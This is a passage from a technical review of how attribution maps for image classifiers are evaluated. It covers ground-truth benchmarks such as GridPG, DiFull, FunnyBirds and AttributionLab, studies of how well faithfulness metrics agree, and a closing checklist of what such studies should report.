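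This matters in practice for RISE. It scores a pixel with no effect at the mean class probability over all masks, which is above zero, so low positive scores cover the whole picture. On VisA, RISE had an AUROC of 0.923, slightly above the 0.919 of WaFR, the search method that Danese and colleagues propose. But RISE's share inside the box was 0.021, compared with 0.648 for WaFR and 0.019 for a random map. When they kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each map, RISE rose to 0.585 and WaFR to 0.658, so most of the original gap came from RISE's low positive scores outside the box.

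### Grids and mosaics of photographs

In the grid pointing game (GridPG), the experimenter joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, computes an attribution map for the score of one class and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. A uniform map gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 1. The background behind an object is part of the correct cell, so a map that marks the water around a boat no longer fails. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) use only photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99, so that each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

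But the network processes the whole grid, so any cell can affect the logit for any class. In one grid, the logit for one dog breed also responded to a dog of another breed in the opposite corner. A map that marks both dogs may be faithful, yet it scores lower on GridPG. The metric therefore relies on an expectation about the network that can be wrong, and it doesn't specify a context in which that expectation should hold.

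Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use mosaics in which two of the four photographs show the target class. They treat the share of the positive scores that falls on those two, which earlier work calls the Focus score, as a kind of precision. They then add measures that use negative scores, such as specificity, which is the fraction of the total absolute score on the other two photographs that is negative. B-cos networks, which produce their own attribution maps, had high precision, but their specificity was close to 0 because their maps contain hardly any negative scores. Low specificity isn't necessarily a fault, because if a photograph of mashed potato has no effect on the logit for "chameleon", the correct scores there are zero.

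Precision ranked the methods fairly consistently on easy mosaics. For tabby cats and sports cars, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement between pictures and about 0 for random rankings, was 0.88 on a ResNet-50. It was 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes and below 0.6 on VGG11. Precision was much lower for two similar breeds of mountain dog, as expected when the same features are evidence for both. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, but no method did well on all their measures. They also warn that a map that marks only one pixel as relevant can get a perfect score, and that maps that mark the background would score well if that background appeared in only one class.

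### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues use a setting they call DiFull, in which each cell passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so no other cell can affect its score. They also put a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will mark both photographs, although only one can affect the score.

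Here the known answer holds in every context, because changing a disconnected cell never changes the score, whatever else is visible and whatever replaces the hidden patches. All the cell's marginal effects are zero, and so is any average of them, including the Shapley value. Replacing pixels does not guarantee this. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that the shape and position of a replaced patch can still influence the network.

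They tested each method on 2,000 maps per setting. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and gradient × input were almost perfect in DiFull, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. On ordinary grids, the same methods placed positive scores outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it. Grad-CAM did well on ordinary grids but marked both photographs of the class in DiFull. It averages the gradients over the whole picture, so it can't distinguish a location that affects the score from one that merely contains similar features. DiPart, a milder version that leaves some connections near the borders between cells, gave similar results.

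Part of Grad-CAM's advantage on ordinary grids comes from explaining only the last layers of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to the same layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Smoothing the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients also closed the gap. The GridPG formula counts only positive scores, so smoothing probably helps by letting positive and negative noise cancel before the negative scores are dropped. On VGG11, smoothing raised the rank correlation between the GridPG results of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.34 to 0.80.

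DiFull doesn't measure how a map divides credit within the connected cell. A map that marks one arbitrary pixel there gets the same perfect result as a map that marks the whole cell evenly. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient. Whether a method passes can also depend on how the network is written. Their later paper shows that rewriting a network in a form that computes exactly the same output can make some versions of LRP give high scores to pixels with no influence.

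### Patches optimised to have no effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, test for the same error without changing the network. They start from a picture of random noise and optimise two patches in it. Patch A raises the score of the class under study. Patch B raises the score of another class, but the optimisation also minimises

[v({A, B}) − v({A})]² + [v({B}) − v(∅)]²

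where v is the score of the class under study. If both terms reach zero, B has no effect on that score with or without A, so they call it a null feature and expect it to get no credit. These are the average results over 1,000 pictures, where lower is better:

| Method | Credit for the null feature |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
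| Gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. The paper describes the numbers as patch B's share of the total credit, but values around 1 would then leave almost none for patch A, so they are more likely to be ratios between the two patches' credit.

The known answer is much less secure than in DiFull, although Khakzar and colleagues say their framework guarantees it. It applies to only two contexts on a noise background, and even there, removing a patch that should have had no effect changed the output by about 7% on average. It also applies only to B as a whole. If the left half of B raises the score by 3 and the right half lowers it by 3, each half has an effect even though the whole patch has none, so a pixel-level map that marks both halves is correct. For the same reason, the derivative inside B need not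 be zero, so the gradient's poor result does not prove that its map is wrong.

The two tests also rank methods in nearly opposite ways. Grad-CAM is among the best methods in this test but fails DiFull, while the gradient is among the worst in this test but almost perfect in DiFull. Apart from the weaker guarantee, a likely reason is that the irrelevant region in DiFull shows the target class, which misleads Grad-CAM. Patch B shows features of a different class, which Grad-CAM can ignore even though it doesn't track location properly.

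In another test, the same researchers use pixels that do affect the score. They optimise two patches so that either one alone gives the same score as both, like the cat's two ears, and expect a method to credit them equally. Extremal perturbation does badly because it usually picks just one. But that answer is correct if the goal is to find the smallest sufficient region, since one patch is enough. Equal credit follows from the symmetry axiom of the Shapley value, not from anything the optimisation establishes about the network.

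### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, to measure how much each part of a bird matters to a network. Every bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. They drew between three and nine versions of each part, which gives 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these at random as species. There are 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. To remove a part, they redraw the bird without it, so there is no hole to fill. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such pictures.

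The correctness test removes one part at a time from the complete bird and computes the rank correlation between the resulting fall in the logit and each part's total score in the map. Other tests check whether the parts a map marks are enough to preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map changes appropriately when it explains a different species.

Redrawing the bird solves the problem of replacement but not the problem of context. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of correctness assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. For the cat with two ears and some fur, this measure would therefore give the Shapley values the worst possible result and occlusion the best, as sensitivity-1 does.

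Such redundancy should be common in this dataset. It uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the species were drawn at random, the remaining four parts would identify about 86% of birds with the tail removed and 96% with the eyes removed. A network that had learned its training task perfectly would therefore keep the same class probabilities after most single removals. The logit can still fall, but the ranking of the parts then depends on changes that hardly affect the classification.

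One of the other tests does allow for redundancy, by listing every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and comparing the map with the set it matches best. But the network may rely on a different set, so a map can get a perfect score for highlighting parts that the network ignores.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, gave the best overall result. Since its patches interact little, the effect of removing a part should depend less on what else is visible. All methods did relatively poorly on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't convey relative importance reliably, or that one number per region simplifies the network too much. The choice of a single context may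 also be part of the reason.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) adopt this definition of importance in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They extend the approach to black-and-white pictures, tables and time series, and find significant limitations in nine widely used methods. They call the drop from removing one component its "true contribution", but when components are redundant, the drop measures only what that component contributes when all the others are present.

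### Networks built by hand

A trained network may not use the evidence that the experimenter planted. *AttributionLab* shows this with a task whose labels depend on objects in the centre and at the edge of each picture. A network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful attribution map would have missed half of the planted evidence. The researchers therefore set the weights of their test network by hand.

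The main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. Its first layers respond only to certain exact colours, and later layers count the pixels of each, so the logit for orange is the number of orange pixels. Each pixel's effect on this logit is the same in every context, because another orange pixel always adds 1 and a blue one adds 0. If we explain the probability of orange instead, an orange pixel always raises it and a blue one always lowers it, by amounts that depend on the other pixels.

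The test measures precision and recall, and a method passes if their combined F1 score is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the map's total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute score of the relevant pixels after the map is divided by its largest absolute value, so a single extreme score shrinks all the others and can lower recall even when the map highlights the right pixels. Recall is highest when all relevant pixels have equal scores. Equal scores are correct for pixels of one colour when the map explains the logit, but they are only a convention for the different colours that lower a probability.

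Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the actual background colour. Occlusion also improved considerably when it used the background colour. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the test ignored signs. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into segments. Grad-CAM passed when the test covered only positive evidence and used a blurred version of the correct answer to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

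Insertion and deletion become unreliable in this set-up when unfamiliar colours trigger arbitrary responses in the network. With this effect, the ranking of methods by insertion had a correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking based on the known relevant pixels, compared with 0.42 without it. For deletion, the correlation was 0.47 with the effect and 0.61 without it.

### From artificial to ordinary classifiers

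According to *AttributionLab*, a method that fails on one network cannot be reliable for every network of that type, but passing on one network doesn't show that it will work on others. The hand-built network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters but is still quite unlike a trained one, whose units rarely respond to a single exact colour. Like *AttributionLab*, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with hand-built models because trained models may ignore the intended features.

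Other recent tests still use a trained network but try to control what it can learn. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Their networks classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the network must rely on the shape, and that any credit given to the background is therefore an error. But a background that doesn't predict the class on average can still affect the score for a particular picture, for instance if it contains a round hat that looks like a circle. The network may also use only the corners of a triangle, whereas the known answer includes the whole shape.

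Planted evidence can also be too easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that visually conspicuous artificial structures, such as lesions inserted into medical scans, may raise the scores of attribution methods. A method could score well by marking whatever is conspicuous, without explaining the network. The second photograph in DiFull guards against this because it is just as conspicuous as the relevant one. Danese and colleagues take a similar precaution by making the network detect a checkerboard among squares with other patterns.

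Their results also show that performance can drop sharply outside the artificial setting. In the pointing game on images 8,192 pixels wide, WaFR hit the checkerboard every time, but it hit the outlined tumour in lymph-node tissue only 52% of the time. Some of the misses may still be faithful to the classifier, which might use evidence outside the outlined tumour. WaFR kept its advantage over other methods more consistently, leading in 79 of 80 comparisons on tissue images of various sizes with about the same number of network runs.

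## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Ordinary photographs have no known correct attribution maps, so researchers have to test metrics indirectly. They check whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order on different pictures, whether it agrees with other metrics meant to measure the same thing, and whether its scores get worse when they damage a map on purpose. A metric that fails these checks is hard to trust, but passing them doesn't show that it measures what it should, because a metric that measured only how smooth a map is could also rank methods very consistently.

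### Pictures as raters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) adapted their checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They treated each picture as a rater scoring the attribution methods, and the metric as the marking scheme. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained all 10,000 test pictures with gradient saliency, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), using an edge detector as a control. They tested AOPC in both removal orders, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, and a correlation test that removes one pixel at a time.

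They measured agreement between pictures with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement between the pictures' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for most-relevant-first removal with the mean colour, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. Most pictures agreed that the edge detector did badly on this test, so including an obviously poor method made the metric look more reliable. The one-pixel test reached only 0.04 with the mean colour and without the edge detector.

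A low α can mean that the metric is noisy or that the best method varies from image to image. Averaging over 10,000 images removes most of the noise, but the two removal orders still ranked the methods in opposite ways. Gradient × input came first when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour, but last when the least relevant pixels were removed first. In that second test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best.

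Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps assign low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. For maps with signed scores, the test removes the most negative pixels first, which should raise the class probability. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, so the probability could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 pictures with a confidence of at most 80%, the signed methods did beat a random order. Some of the reversal therefore seems to come from tracking a probability near its upper limit. Tomsett and colleagues stress that testing one network on one dataset can show only that metrics are sometimes unreliable.

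### Eight datasets and a pilot study

Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to many more metrics and to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Most pairs of different metrics correlated weakly. Versions of the same metric that differed only in what replaced the pixels correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. The lowest of these correlations was between insertion with the mean colour and insertion with random values.

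No metric ranked methods most consistently on every dataset, though insertion was among the least consistent on nearly all of them. A ranking of attribution methods from one dataset may also not hold on another, even with the same metric. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT for 60% to 80% of images by most metrics, while on the digits DeepLIFT did better for most images by almost every metric.

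They recommend choosing metrics with a small pilot study. In their example, they ran every metric on 64 ImageNet pictures, discarded those with an α below 0.3 and kept one version of each remaining metric. Grad-CAM then beat DeepSHAP on most of these metrics but clearly lost on two, one that removes whole segments of the picture and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. The pilot reduces computation and duplication, but selecting for a high α favours any metric that ranks methods consistently, including one that consistently ranks smooth maps higher.

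### Correlations that come from the pictures

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested eight methods on ImageNet. For each method, they correlated the results of different metrics across pictures. The table gives the range over the eight methods for a ResNet-50:

| Metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |
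| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Insertion and pointing game | −0.22 to −0.13 |
| Deletion and pointing game | −0.05 to 0.09 |

They say they first reverse some metrics so that all point in the same direction. A negative correlation between insertion and deletion then means that maps that score well on insertion tend to score poorly on deletion. They conclude that the two metrics define a good explanation in opposite ways, and they advise against the pointing game because it hardly correlates with any other metric.

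The conclusion about insertion and deletion does not follow, because differences between the pictures could produce the same numbers. Every map explained the picture's true class, although the network misclassified about a quarter of the pictures. If the true class has a probability of 0.05, the areas under both curves are likely to be tiny, which counts as a bad insertion score and a good deletion score. If the probability is 0.95, both areas will usually be larger, which counts as a good insertion score and a bad deletion score. The two metrics would therefore have a strong negative correlation even if all the maps were equally good. Deletion and ROAD would correlate positively for the same reason, since low values are better for both.

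Tomsett and colleagues' correlations have a similar weakness. For DeepSHAP, the falls in probability under the two removal orders correlated at 0.77. If the network barely recognises an image once any pixels are missing, the probability falls sharply in both orders, which is a good result when the most relevant pixels are removed first but a bad one when the least relevant are removed first.

Testing whether two metrics disagree about maps requires comparing different maps of the same pictures. Vandersmissen and Oramas did this by blurring the SmoothGrad maps. Blurring improved SmoothGrad's ROAD value from 0.447, the worst of the eight methods, to 0.185, the third best. It also improved the insertion result but made the deletion result slightly worse. Deletion and ROAD therefore moved in opposite directions, although they had correlated at 0.70 across pictures for SmoothGrad.

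Insertion and deletion also conflict in their comparison of methods. Coarse maps, such as those from RISE and Grad-CAM, scored better on insertion, and finer maps scored better on deletion. This matches the earlier finding that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones.

### Damaging maps on purpose

F-Fidelity added noise to maps and checked whether each metric ranked the maps by how much noise had been added. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general test called MetaQuantus, which disturbs the picture or the network's parameters either slightly or severely. A metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay about the same after a slight disturbance, and its scores should change clearly after a severe one.

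These tests can reveal that a metric hardly responds to the map at all, which a high α cannot do. But they rely on the experimenter knowing which changes make a map worse. Adding noise makes a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a metric that measured only smoothness would pass. This matters in practice because Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD tend to give smooth maps better scores even when the smoothing adds no information.

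### Nine metrics in 2026

A more recent paper, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, applies nine metrics to three datasets and two networks. It mainly compares versions of integrated gradients (IG) that differ in their baseline or in the path from the baseline to the image. Expected gradients average over baselines from the training data, guided IG chooses its path by the size of the gradients, blur IG starts from a blurred image, and Flow-IG follows a path produced by a generative model.

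The paper's own method, expected Gaussian IG, averages over 16 baselines of random noise. The table compares it with the best of nine other methods, leaving out the paper's other variants and methods tested on only one network:

| Metric | Best of the nine | Its result | Expected Gaussian IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Flow-IG | 0.136 | 0.090 |
| Insertion | Expected gradients | 0.372 | 0.458 |
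| Faithfulness correlation | Flow-IG | 0.074 | 0.207 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.358 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Flow-IG | 0.369 | 0.550 |
| Pointing game | Blur IG | 0.840 | 0.851 |
| Top-K intersection | Guided IG | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Guided IG | 0.662 | 0.651 |
| Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) | Expected gradients | 0.478 | 0.400 |

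Monotonicity correlation and faithfulness estimate also test whether larger attribution scores go with larger changes in the output. Five of the nine methods lead on at least one metric. The absolute gradient ranks second on insertion and last on deletion, so reporting only one of these two tests could make it look either very good or very bad.

Expected Gaussian IG, by contrast, comes first on seven metrics and second on the other two, so metrics can agree about a large improvement even when they disagree about the other methods. The method had some advantages, however. It used 1,600 gradient steps per picture, while standard integrated gradients used 100. Its baselines also average to mid-grey, close to the mean colour that all five perturbation tests used as the replacement. The version with a single noise baseline uses 100 steps, the same as standard integrated gradients. It still beats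 Flow-IG at deletion, but it does not beat expected gradients at insertion.

### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues explain such disagreements with their three-part description of metrics. With ν for the choice of altered pictures, ℓ for the assessment of each one and A for the way of combining the assessments, it reads:

faithfulness = A_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω) ]

where ω is one comparison between the original picture and an altered one. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. These are four of the eight:

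| Metric | Altered pictures | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared error of the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | Predicted and actual drop | Correlation |
| AOPC | Highest-scoring pixels removed, at several depths | Actual drop | Average |
| Insertion | Highest-scoring pixels restored, at several depths | Model score | Average |

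Infidelity and AOPC both average over comparisons between images, but they compare different images and score the comparisons differently. Tests that change the model, such as ROAR, do not fit this form.

They then prove that three metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite ways. The proof uses a picture with four features, which we can think of as patches. With all four visible, the model score is 20. Removing patch 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three maps compete:

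| Scores for patches 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only those two remain (lower is better) | Drop when those two disappear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The last two columns show sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is computed here by removing one patch at a time, so the first map predicts every drop in score exactly and has an infidelity of zero. The second map is best on sufficiency, because its two highest patches, 2 and 3, give a score of 7 when shown alone, while the first map's two highest give 1. The third map is best on comprehensiveness, because removing its two highest patches, 3 and 4, lowers the score by 19. Each map is best on a different metric, so any two of the metrics rank some pair of maps in opposite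 orders.

Redundancy causes much of the conflict. When only patches 1 and 2 are visible, the score is 1. Adding patch 3 raises it to 19, adding patch 4 instead raises it to 18, and adding both raises it to 20. Patches 3 and 4 are near-substitutes, like the cat's two ears, so removing just one of them when the other three patches are visible lowers the score by at most 2, which hides their importance. Noise and distracting patches can't explain the reversal, because the example has no noise and the score never falls when a patch becomes visible. The example shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in trained networks.

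### Whether one map can be best on every metric

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe a map that is optimal on ten metrics at once, four that correlate scores with drops and six that use only the ranking. (Their version of infidelity is a correlation instead of a squared error.) The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that some map has the highest possible correlation between predicted and actual effects for every collection of patch sets.
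2. Apply this to just two sets. A correlation between two points is +1 or −1, so if the map gave the higher total to the set with the smaller effect, another map would do better. The map must therefore put all sets of patches in the right order.
3. The k highest-scoring patches have the largest total of any k patches, so removing them has the largest effect. This holds for every k, which makes the map's order optimal for deletion, and similar reasoning covers the other ranking tests.

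The paper claims to establish that such a map exists, but its first step assumes it. The assumption is very strong, because one number per patch must order the effects of all 2^n sets of patches.

The three-patch cat shows how it can fail. Removing the fur alone has a larger effect than removing one ear, so the fur must have a higher score than either ear. The scores of an ear and the fur then add up to more than the scores of the two ears, although removing both ears has a larger effect than removing an ear and the fur.

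Shanklin and colleagues' example also violates the assumption. Removing patch 1 has a larger effect than removing patch 3, so under the assumption, removing patches 1 and 2 should lower the score more than removing patches 2 and 3. But removing 1 and 2 lowers it by 14, while removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 15.

The two results are therefore compatible. A map that orders every set correctly is also best on the ranking tests, but for some models no such map exists. If the metrics use rank correlation, one does exist when every patch contributes a positive amount and the model score rises with the sum of the visible contributions. Hama and colleagues had shown that in this case one order is best for both insertion and deletion.

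Guo and colleagues also trained a network to approximate the ideal map. They ranked it against 14 other methods on six image tasks and averaged its rank over the ten metrics. It had the best average rank on every task, but that average was between 2.9 and 4.4. A method that was best on every metric would average 1, so other methods did better on many metrics. The comparison also favored their method, because they used the same ten metrics to select its training examples and allowed LIME and KernelSHAP only ten samples per picture.

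On ImageNet with the transformer DeiT, the trained explainer had a monotonicity correlation of 0.884 but a faithfulness correlation of only 0.026. The second number suggests that its scores barely predict the effects of removing arbitrary sets of patches, which the ideal map is meant to predict. On a small table of health data, the faithfulness correlation was 0.788. Interactions between image patches may explain part of the difference, though the image task may also have been harder to learn.

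### Noise, different questions or no single property

Some of the disagreement between metrics behaves like measurement noise, which more samples and more pictures would reduce. Gevaert and colleagues found that sensitivity-n gave a much clearer signal on large pictures when they removed random segments instead of random pixels. But Tomsett and colleagues' opposite rankings remained after averaging over 10,000 pictures, and exact calculations for three or four patches also give conflicting results.

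Shanklin and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the metrics test different claims. A high score can mean that the prediction depends on the patch, that the patch helps to produce the prediction by itself, or that removing the patch lowers the model score by that amount. A map can be correct under one interpretation and wrong under another. This explains the conflict between insertion and deletion well, and it fits the higher correlations between versions of the same metric.

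They use a loan example to show how a purpose can help to choose between such claims. A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the evidence for refusal, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would help the applicant more, because it would remove the full 4. If the notice is meant to help people find errors, this counts against the Shapley ranking. Removing one factor at a time is not clearly better, because it assigns zero to both of two factors when either alone is enough for the penalty.

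The third reading is that "faithfulness" does not name a single property. Shanklin and colleagues reject this for the metrics they study, since all of them compare a claim with the model's outputs. However, their definition admits only metrics of this kind, which partly explains why the metrics appear unified. They acknowledge that a faithful map could instead be required to follow the network's internal computation. Zhang and McMillan's test for pathway rerouting is closer to that view, and a map can fail it despite an excellent insertion result. More data would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success.

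Most of the lasting disagreement between tests that remove or insert pixels seems to arise because they measure different things, with noise adding to it. Some metrics are still less acceptable than others. When the shape of a mask reveals the class, or a grey patch triggers an arbitrary response, the test may not measure anything the experimenter meant to measure. Two ways of filling in removed pixels may be competing ways to measure the same kind of absence, or they may define different kinds of absence.

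### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution results have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a checklist for stating these. Shanklin and colleagues ask for the same openness about metrics, with a reason for each choice. For tests on images, the evidence points to these items:

- the claim that the map is supposed to make, and why the metric tests it;
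- the size of the patches, the replacement, the number of patches removed at each step, and the treatment of negative and equal scores;
- the class under explanation, whether the model score is a logit or a probability, and whether misclassified pictures are included;
- how the study assesses and combines the responses, and whether high or low values are good;
- results for a random order and an edge detector in the same set-up;
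- the variation between pictures, including the share of pictures on which one method beats another;
- every metric that the experimenters computed, and which of them they used to design or tune a method.

The share of pictures on which one method beats another is useful because a method may have the better mean while winning on only slightly more than half of the pictures. A study that correlates metrics should also report whether it compared different maps of the same picture or one method's maps of different pictures.

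With these details, researchers can replace "method A is more faithful than method B" with a claim that others can check. They might report that, on 70% of correctly classified pictures, A's ten highest-ranked patches preserved more of the class probability than B's when all other patches were filled with the mean colour. This result would not show whether the network could classify the pictures correctly without those ten patches.
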